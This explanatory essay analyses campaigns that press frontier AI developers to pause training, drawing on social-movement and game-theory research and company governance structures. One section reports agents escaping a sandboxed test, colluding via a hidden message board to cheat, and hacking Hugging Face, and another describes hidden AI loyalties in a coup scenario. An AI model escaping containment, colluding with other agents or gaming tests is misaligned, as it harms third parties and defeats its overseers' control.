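# How campaigns outside government press AI developers and unauthorised deployers to stop unsafe activity

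## Who presses AI companies to stop, and what they ask for

On 11 July 2026 a few hundred people marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stop the AI Race, a group led by the activist and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, organised the march. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), the group's one demand is that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly promise to pause the development of its most advanced models if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) says he attended because the companies could conceivably meet this demand, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

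Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* describes the group's goal as an international agreement that includes China and pauses the training of larger AI systems. People would keep using existing systems, while companies moved their researchers to narrower applications and safety work.

Several campaigns outside government try to make AI companies halt activities that the campaigns consider dangerous. A halt is a temporary or permanent stop to a named activity, which may be a training run (the long computation that produces a model), the release of a finished model, the operation of a system already in use, or a whole line of research. A conditional pause is a promise to stop if the main rivals credibly stop too. Most demands go to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time.

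Private politics is pressure aimed directly at a company rather than at changing the law. Whether a campaign counts depends on whom it makes demands of, not where it rallies. On 20 October 2026, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office calling for a freeze on AI development, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that they wanted Congress to act. Many campaigns make demands of both companies and government. When Stop the AI Race marched again on 17 September, the protesters told staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, then walked to City Hall and asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

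Campaigns also target unauthorised deployers, people or groups that run an AI system without permission from its owner or the law. They include anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs a copy, or who keeps a service running after a court has forbidden it.

### Actors and targets

Campaign groups are the most visible actors. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, wrote the best-known early appeal for a pause in March 2023. Two months later, the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI. Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, was founded in August 2026 by a coalition that included climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. These groups can draw attention, but they are outside the companies and depend largely on what the companies disclose.

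Staff know more and are harder to replace. In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development should that become necessary, Fortune (2026) reports, but did not demand that their employers stop. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their reasoning that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to pace the whole field. The signatories include people whom other campaigns march against, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

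Former staff have inside knowledge and can no longer be fired, though what they know goes out of date. Investors and customers can withhold money. Professional bodies can set rules for a discipline. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites as a precedent the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources) before a conference at Asilomar in 1975 drew up rules for resuming them. Elected politicians sometimes join in without using their legislative powers. For example, PauseAI publicises a letter in which British parliamentarians call on Google DeepMind to honour its safety commitments.

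Campaigns usually target the chief executive, because that person can commit the company in public. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI (2026) says its Safety and Security Committee receives regular briefings on the company's controls, so campaigners can address that committee too. Research leads influence what the company trains next, and some already share the campaigners' worry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A research lead with this view may be a better audience for a campaign than an unconvinced chief executive.

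Unauthorised deployers may have none of these offices. There may be no board to write to, and no building to stand outside.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, was an early public demand for a halt, made about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signatories said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance.

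The demand was narrower than its title implies. The Future of Life Institute suggested that a pause might apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power. The demand did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers whom the institute had consulted on the text, signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By the end of March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. The text had leaked onto social media before its launch, and people maliciously added the names of some who had never signed. The institute then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, which are better evidence of who supported the letter than the total is.

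The letter's call for a six-month pause drew criticism from opposite sides. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite stop. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the harms of AI, was among those who objected that the letter drew attention away from problems that existing systems were already causing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that it lacked technical detail about where to pause, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. His reply was awkward for the campaign because it is hard for outsiders to distinguish a company that has agreed to pause from one that is between large training runs.

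No company paused in response. Six months later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that the companies acknowledged a possible need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen. After a year, Aguirre (2024) concluded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. His verdict is easy to believe because he had every reason to claim a success if there had been one.

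In its answers to questions about the letter, the institute had already supposed that the companies would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue. It hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure, but the letter didn't set out how to get all the companies to commit once one was willing. A conditional pause is meant to provide a way, since a chief executive can promise it without stopping first.

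### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI gave campaigners a concrete example to cite. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, counts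 about 1,200 agents that helped one another cheat through an unsanctioned message board, 700 of which joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on the company's technical account, reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and delayed some of its largest training runs. Campaigners began using the incident in their case within weeks. KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) lists "unprovoked hacking" among the concerns that the organisers raised in September, and Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) presents the staff statement of July as following the incident.

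### What would satisfy each demand

A campaign needs some way of knowing that it has won. The five main demands differ a good deal in this respect.

**Withdrawing a deployed model** is the easiest demand to check, because customers lose access and anyone with an account can test whether the model is still available. The company could still serve a few clients under private contracts, which outsiders would not see. The check also fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall the others. The large pause campaigns have mostly not asked for withdrawal. Both the 2023 letter and Stop the AI Race leave existing systems in use.

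**Withhold a new model.** Outsiders can see whether a developer has met this demand because launches are public. In the same week as the 2023 letter, another group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models. But a model can do harm before anyone releases it. The model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. In July, OpenAI could have kept a promise to withhold that model without preventing the attack.

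Outsiders can tell very little about whether a company has cancelled a training run. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that a company which quietly carried on while others paused could take the lead. Anthropic has some interest in this argument, since it makes its own readiness to pause depend on better means of checking. But OpenAI's account of the July incident supports it. In May and June OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release, and outsiders heard of the one behind the attack only after the break-in. Information was also poorly shared within OpenAI. One team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, yet the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July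 did not know that the board existed. A threshold of computing power, such as the one the Future of Life Institute proposed, would define which runs are forbidden, but someone with access would still have to measure the computing power used.

Some campaigns ask for an end to a line of research. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. In 2026 much of the concern has moved to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each new system could then speed up work on the next. Anthropic judges that the field is "not there yet", but warns that full automation of this cycle could come sooner than most institutions are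 prepared for.

An outsider would struggle to tell whether such research had stopped, because it uses the same people, code and computers as ordinary product work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It isn't obvious when this kind of help becomes the research that campaigners want to forbid, so a company could honestly disagree with them about whether it had stopped.

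Stop the AI Race asks chief executives to promise publicly that their companies will pause if rivals credibly stop too. Much of the demand's appeal is that anyone can check whether a chief executive has made the promise. It is harder to tell whether the company would keep it, because somebody would first have to verify that training runs had halted at every major company, in several countries. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Stop the AI Race's one-sentence demand leaves all of this open. A published commitment may also only shift the argument to whether the company has honoured it, as in PauseAI's campaign over what it calls Google DeepMind's broken promises.

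How close the companies have come to meeting the demand depends on how strictly one reads it. In July, Financial Express reported that they had not directly responded to the group, although the group's website cites a January interview in which the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, reacted to the idea of a collective pause with "I think so". Anthropic has gone further, writing that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, provided that systems for checking this existed. Sloan reads this as the marchers' demand with a few extra clauses, but the differences matter because an expectation is weaker than a commitment and the checking systems have yet to be built.

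Anthropic wants the means of verification before it would act, while Trazzi wants the promises first and expects enforcement to follow from them. At the group's first march, in March 2026, he said that once everyone has agreed to a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

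## When a company gives in to pressure

Whether a chief executive makes such a promise, and later keeps it, depends largely on what the company expects to lose either way. In the *Conclusion* to his book on the US civil rights movement, Luders (2010) argues that comparing two costs generally predicts how a movement's target will respond. The disruption cost is what the target expects to lose by refusing the demand, and the concession cost is what it expects to lose by granting it. In the simplest version of the rule, a target gives in when the disruption cost is larger.

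The 1960 lunch-counter sit-ins in Greensboro, North Carolina, involved both costs. Protesters against segregation occupied seats in downtown stores, and many regular customers stayed away. A Woolworth's manager put the cost to his store at about $200,000, and its profits fell by half that year. The concession cost was the business the store might lose from white customers who objected to integration. Woolworth's and other stores eventually agreed to integrate.

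People can give in to pressure without changing their minds. Sidney Smyer, a property tycoon in Birmingham, Alabama, led the local elite's push for integration after a boycott in 1963. "I'm still a segregationist," he said that May, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*. Campaigners may therefore not need to persuade a chief executive that AI is dangerous, but a company that halts only because of pressure has good reason to resume when the pressure lifts.

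In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio set out the four responses that Luders predicts, depending on a target's disruption and concession costs. A target follows local custom if both costs are low, concedes if only the disruption cost is high, and resists if only the concession cost is high. If both are high, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. Both are probably high for a frontier developer facing a serious campaign for a halt, so delays and partial measures are more likely than a clear yes or no.

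### Demands, threats and rewards

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turn a similar idea into a formal model. A campaign makes a demand, promises a reward *r* if the company complies and threatens harm *h* if it refuses. Write π(x₀) for the company's profit under its current practices and π(x_D) for its profit if it meets the demand. The company concedes if and only if

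π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

Rearranging gives *h* + *r* ≥ π(x₀) − π(x_D). The right-hand side is the concession cost, and *h* is the disruption cost. The reward, *r*, might be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise to leave the company alone.

That promise matters because a company that changes its practices early to avoid a campaign gains nothing if activists respond by asking for more. If it expects this, it won't move early. Baron and Diermeier think an activist group can solve the problem by building a reputation for sparing companies that make substantial changes, but one group cannot commit other groups to doing the same. A chief executive considering a conditional pause has the same worry, because a different group may demand an unconditional halt the next day.

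In the model, activists also demand more of a company they expect to respond, and threaten it with more harm. The Rainforest Action Network, a US environmental group, chose Ford over General Motors as the target of a climate campaign, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford's chief executive had supported environmental causes, and the company's single prominent brand was easier to attack. AI developers that talk openly about danger may also attract campaigns because they seem likely to respond, which gives them some incentive to appear stubborn.

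Some targets won't give in whatever the threat, and Baron and Diermeier allow for companies that refuse on principle. Turner and De Fazio found a political example when they tested Luders' scheme on the Northern Ireland government's response to civil rights protests in 1968. William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced high costs whether he conceded or resisted, so the scheme predicted that he would waver. He resisted throughout, lost his job and went on opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the scheme needs to include emotional and ideological costs. That would explain Craig's resistance, but it would also make the scheme harder to test, because almost any refusal can be attributed to conviction afterwards.

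### A worked example

Suppose campaigners ask a frontier developer to halt a training run for a year. In this invented example, the delay would cost the company $3bn in revenue, and it would lose another $7bn if its rivals carried on and pulled ahead. The campaign can credibly threaten the company with $3.5bn in losses from departing customers and staff.

If the company would be halting alone, conceding costs $10bn and refusing costs $3.5bn, so it refuses. If its rivals would stop too, conceding costs $7bn less, or $3bn, so it concedes. The campaign is equally strong in both cases. The campaign would have to nearly triple its threat to make this company halt alone.

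A conditional pause still requires pressure, because without the threat the company would lose $3bn by halting alongside its rivals and would lose nothing by continuing.

Campaigners can also try to change what a company's leaders believe about the danger. Leaders who take the possibility of a costly accident seriously will count the expected loss as part of the cost of continuing. Suppose an accident would cost the company $100bn, and halting would prevent it. Leaving accidents aside, halting costs $6.5bn more than enduring the campaign, so the company should halt once its leaders think the chance of an accident is above 6.5%. Good evidence might convince them that the chance is that high without the company losing any customers. It might also make the halt last longer, because the reason for stopping would remain after the protests ended.

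### Two companies, two games

The analysis so far has treated the rivals' decision as fixed, but in practice each company tries to guess what the others will do. In this example, two identical companies, A and B, each face a $3.5bn threat. The tables show gains and losses in billions of dollars, with A's result first in each pair.

If one company halts alone, it loses $7bn of business to its rival. Suppose the rival, as the only company still training, also takes on $7bn in extra accident risk, lawsuits and scrutiny. The lead is then worth nothing overall, so continuing costs $3.5bn whether or not the other company halts. This is an **assurance game**, in which each side is willing to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

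| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | −3, −3 | −10, −3.5 |
| **A continues** | −3.5, −10 | −3.5, −3.5 |

Company A does better by halting if company B halts, and by continuing if B continues. Both companies prefer halting together to continuing together, but they can both end up continuing if neither trusts the other to stop. It can be enough for each to promise to halt if the other does, because once each company believes the other's promise, it has no reason to break its own.

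With these numbers, however, A should halt only if it thinks B is at least 93% likely to halt too, because A loses so much if B carries on. If there were four independent rivals and any one of them could inflict the full loss, A would need to be about 98% sure that each would halt. A stronger campaign lowers the confidence A needs. If the threat rose to $6bn, A could halt with only 57% confidence that a single rival would do the same.

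Without the extra accident risk, lawsuits and scrutiny, the company that continues alone keeps the $7bn, loses $3.5bn to the campaign and ends up $3.5bn ahead. This is a **prisoner's dilemma**, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | −3, −3 | −10, +3.5 |
| **A continues** | +3.5, −10 | −3.5, −3.5 |

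Both companies continue and lose $3.5bn each, although each would lose only $3bn if both halted. Promises don't help much, because a company that believes its rival's promise expects to gain $6.5bn by secretly breaking its own, making $3.5bn instead of losing $3bn.

A penalty can remove that temptation if the company expects to pay it. Any penalty above $6.5bn would be enough if inspectors were certain to detect a secret training run, but it would have to exceed $13bn if they had only a 50% chance of detecting it. Verification and penalties are therefore both necessary, because inspectors alone can only report a breach, and a penalty may never be imposed if nobody is checking for breaches.

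Trazzi's approach of seeking promises first is reasonable if the companies are in an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma ought to want verification first, as Anthropic does. Outsiders cannot see the companies' real payoffs, and the companies may misjudge one another's. Verification is useful in either game, so it is safer to seek the promises and start work on verification at the same time.

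The campaign also has to press both companies. If it threatens only A, then B loses $3bn by halting alongside A and nothing by continuing. B never halts, so A can promise to halt if B does and never have to keep that promise. Campaigners who get a promise from the most sympathetic company may therefore achieve very little until they put similar pressure on the least sympathetic one.

### The objection that someone worse will take the lead

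A company that halts alone could lose money and also make the world more dangerous. The company that stops is likely to be the one that worries most about safety. Its customers and researchers may move to a competitor that worries less, or another country may take the lead. Its safety staff would no longer work with the most capable systems, and it would have less influence over the industry. If a rival would train an equivalent system a few months later anyway, the halt would delay such a system by only those months.

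A chief executive may accept that the next AI system could cause a disaster and still not halt development, because they think a competitor would build it less carefully. A halt removes only the risk that the company itself adds. Convincing the executive that AI is more dangerous might even lead them to work faster.

The objection is a good one, but every developer can use it. If each company considers itself the careful one, they will all continue and cite the others as the reason. Campaigners say this is why they ask for a conditional promise, which a company cannot reject merely by pointing to its rivals.

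There is also some evidence that one concession can lead to others. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over financing environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase and urge them to make similar changes. Baron and Diermeier explain that a company that has accepted higher costs wants its competitors to bear them too. Similarly, in the group's timber campaign, once Home Depot had agreed to phase out wood from old-growth forests, Lowe's agreed too, before any of the advertisements prepared against it had run.

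I would be wrong to expect a training halt to spread so easily.

Citigroup could bear the cost of a stricter lending policy for months while its rivals decided what to do. A developer that stops training for that long may fall behind, although one with a comfortable lead could stop briefly and stay ahead.

The reply is weakest when the rival is in another country. Marches in San Francisco and resignations from American companies barely disrupt a Chinese developer, so private pressure gives it no reason to halt. A promise that depends on every major company in the world may therefore never take effect. Campaigners who want an international agreement that includes China have recognised this problem, but solving it requires governments.

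### Evidence from campaigns in other industries

Brayden King, who studies organisations at Northwestern University, has produced much of the evidence on whether pressure hurts companies. In 2007 he and the sociologist Sarah Soule published a study of protests and share prices. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) is a similar analysis of boycotts.

King and Soule studied 342 protests against publicly traded companies, all reported in the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share returns, from 20 days before the protest to five days after it, with an estimate based on how the shares normally moved with the market. On average, shares returned about 1% less than expected. The shortfall was 0.4% when they left out protests that coincided with other major company news, such as a takeover or an earnings announcement.

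The subject of the protest mattered more than its size. In a further analysis of 255 protests, returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the protest concerned labour issues and 5.5 points lower when it concerned consumers. Each additional paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further drop of 0.1 points. The number of protesters made no detectable difference.

A 1% fall in share price takes $10bn off the value of a company worth $1 trillion. That figure does not belong in the worked example as a disruption cost, because it is a paper loss to shareholders that may reverse within weeks, and the company still has its customers and staff. King and Soule also did not measure whether the companies gave in.

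King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation had already declined. Attention may not be the whole cause, since journalists may also give more space to boycotts that look likely to win.

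A 2011 study covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies. About 25% of the boycotts produced a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national press coverage. Companies with high reputations attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies that did not appear in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired firms.

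Lost sales seem to explain less of a company's decision to give in than one might expect. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says the typical boycott has little effect on revenue and attributes most of boycotts' influence to the threat to a company's reputation. But *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s, and $50m in sales that Fruit of the Loom lost during a 2009 boycott over the closure of a factory in Honduras.

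A success rate of one in four would be remarkable for a campaign to halt AI training, but many of the concessions in these studies were easy to make. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Other companies offer only gestures. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes it considered immoral, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". Soule distinguishes concrete concessions from symbolic ones, and an AI company under pressure will often find a symbolic one much easier to make than a halt.

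People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) campaigned against animal testing by cosmetics and pharmaceutical companies. The campaigns succeeded against the cosmetics companies but failed against the pharmaceutical companies, according to 1999 research by Monroe Friedman, cited by Baron and Diermeier. Baron and Diermeier report no success rates or effect sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the campaigns achieved.

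They suggest that the public could take part more easily in the cosmetics campaigns, because most patients can't switch medicines the way shoppers can switch shampoos. The concession cost was probably also higher for drug companies, which relied on animal tests to develop their products and get them approved. A frontier developer looks more like a drug company in that respect, because training new models is central to its business.

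### The comparison with genetically modified crops

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s is an attractive precedent for AI campaigners. Fairly small groups of protesters took on large companies over a profitable new technology, and Europe stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

Public opposition rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. GM crops had arrived in Europe in 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis, and Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in 1997. Both events made people more uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing, though neither had anything to do with the safety of GM food. Campaigners made good use of this unease. The British supermarket Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European chains followed by the spring of 1999. The halt to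 new approvals began that June.

The supermarkets fit the cost model well. Their disruption cost was high because they feared losing customers, and their concession cost was low because they could replace GM ingredients without giving up their main business. The seed companies had far more to lose and did not stop voluntarily. Their customers and European governments shut them out of the market.

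Governments probably mattered more than the supermarkets. Several European countries began banning individual GM crops in 1997, before the large chains acted, and campaigners had allies in office, including Green parties. The corporate campaigns strengthened a trend that had already started. AI campaigners cannot count on the same political help, and consumers would give up more if a campaign succeeded. GM food offered shoppers few noticeable benefits, whereas many people use AI systems every day. A halt to training would at least leave them with the systems they already have.

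Another proposed difference is that AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotech companies did. OpenAI lost about $540m in 2022 while developing ChatGPT, which suggests that its backers were investing in a future product rather than that year's sales. Many people use AI systems for free, so they have no payments to withhold. The systems also have so many uses that a complete boycott would be difficult.

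The argument is right about weak consumer boycotts, but it overstates the contrast. Biotech companies also spent for years before they had much to sell. Global sales of GM seed were only about $75m in 1995, then reached $2.3bn in 1999. The 2022 loss is also weak evidence about a developer that has since come to depend on paying business customers, who can take their money elsewhere. Even a company that ignores this year's profit needs investors and skilled researchers. However, indifference to short-term losses does raise the concession cost of halting alone, because a company that cares mainly about its future position will see falling behind as a very large loss.

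The European campaign against GM crops also fell short of stopping the technology. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, as activists destroyed test crops and the market closed. But the seed companies kept selling elsewhere. By 2018, European farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, while American farmers were growing more than 70 million.

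## Why it matters that a few people control the technology

The seed companies lost most of the European market because supermarkets and governments stopped cooperating with them. The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) built a general theory on this kind of dependence in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*. He argues that rulers have no power of their own. They depend on other people to accept their authority, to provide skills, money and materials, and to serve as the police or soldiers who punish disobedience, and those people can stop doing so.

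A refusal to cooperate hurts a ruler more when more people refuse and when the ruler needs them more. Sharp adds that they have to refuse together and keep refusing under punishment, since a ruler can deal with individuals one by one. He was writing about governments, but a chief executive also depends on other people to carry out orders. Elite defection happens when people whose cooperation a leader needs withdraw their support, and a campaign against an AI company has to work out whose cooperation the company's leaders need.

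### Whose cooperation the companies need

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argues that AI staff have bargaining power because their skills are scarce and companies can't carry on with only a few of them. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. A 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten values good AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars each, and suggests that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

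Chip makers and cloud companies could stop a training run more quickly than researchers could, because a developer cannot easily find that much computing power elsewhere. But these companies make money from every run, and investors have a similar interest in growth. In late 2024, investors put $6.6bn into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional business, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. OpenAI restructured the following year, so investors had leverage but used it to make the company more commercial.

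Large customers can move to a rival, though each usually provides only part of a developer's income. Governments are customers too, and they can also forbid an activity. Researchers are probably the most likely to share the campaigners' worries, but their work is also what developers are trying hardest to automate.

### Why supporters stay loyal

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) uses selectorate theory to explain why some leaders can take their supporters for granted. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office.

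Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everybody. Suppose a leader has $1,000 to spend, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, each can get $100 and will prefer the cash, but if the leader needs 100, each can get only $10 and will prefer the public good.

Safety is largely a public good. A company that depends on a few dozen researchers can pay them extremely well to accept a risk that everyone else shares.

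Supporters who help a challenger take over may lose their rewards, because the new leader can choose a coalition from the whole selectorate. In the model, their chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S. When that chance is small, supporters have a lot to lose by switching sides, so the current leader can keep them loyal while offering them less.

Researchers do not formally choose a chief executive, so the theory fits an AI company only loosely. An example with invented numbers can still help show how automation could affect researchers. Suppose a developer needs 200 researchers and only 1,000 people in the world can do the work, so that W/S is 20%. If all 200 refuse to work on a project, the company will probably negotiate, because replacing them would mean recruiting a quarter of the other 800, many of whom work for rivals or have the same objections.

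Now suppose AI systems can do the work of 10,000 such researchers. Counting these systems as possible replacements raises S to 11,000 and lowers W/S to 1.8%. All 200 people could still resign, but the project would continue because the company could cover their work with 2% of its AI capacity.

The change in the ratio understates how much the researchers have lost. A disloyal researcher's risk of exclusion rises from 80% to about 98%, which may not matter much to someone already prepared to take the risk. It matters far more that the company could now do without human researchers altogether, a possibility selectorate theory leaves out because it assumes that a leader always needs some supporters.

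Partial automation could weaken or strengthen researchers' power to stop work by striking. If AI systems did half of every researcher's work, the company would need only 100 of its 200 researchers, and the other 100 could strike without stopping anything. But if the systems did everything except choose experiments and judge the results, the few people who did those jobs would be even harder to replace than before.

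A review published by the Independent Institute called the book-length version of the theory persuasive, but complained that it sometimes seemed to explain historical events after the fact. An analyst could just as easily explain any AI company's behaviour afterwards by deciding who its essential supporters must have been.

### How much of the research AI does already

Most of the figures come from the companies, which benefit from looking advanced. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

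The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The system can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

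In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) checked this independently by giving AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are too few to show how often this happens, but they fit OpenAI's description of a system that carries out research tasks well and still needs people to direct it.

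Researchers therefore still have a good deal of leverage, but they may soon lose it. The Astral Codex Ten post urges them to act soon because AI could start to make them obsolete as early as next year. Belfield warned in 2020 that staff might lose bargaining power if their companies moved from research to more routine implementation. He expected less skilled people to do the routine work, but AI systems now do much of it.

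Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) goes much further, arguing that advanced AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and this need spreads power through a society. A chief executive could replace employees with AI systems that obey only him, then order those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, without any human employee having to know. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing because AI systems would do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could eventually manage without his closest allies too.

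This scenario requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber-attack, along with robots that can do physical work. Forethought says such systems would be far more capable than those of April 2025. But to ignore its own researchers, a company needs only systems that are good at AI research. It would still depend on the people who run power stations and chip factories, so suppliers and governments may keep their leverage for some time after researchers have lost theirs.

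AI systems may also refuse orders. Forethought recommends that developers train them not to insert hidden loyalties or help anyone evade security, and that several independent parties have access to the most capable systems. A system that reliably refused would provide some of the same protection as a dissenting employee. But the leaders it might have to refuse also decide how the company trains it.

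### Who can formally order a halt

At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the commercial company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general gave the committee this power in October 2025.

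Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that the committee also oversees safety practices while models are still in development. So even though the Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased model, the committee could presumably have demanded changes beforehand if it had known about the problem.

The Foundation is not very independent of the company it controls. In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, counted only two Foundation directors, out of 11, who did not also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. The other nine have duties to the company's investors as well as to the nonprofit's mission. Campaigners who want the committee to use its powers might do best to start with Kolter and Christiano.

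At Anthropic, an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through the board. The company's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and they kept this control when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. They cast these votes as a block, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can decide.

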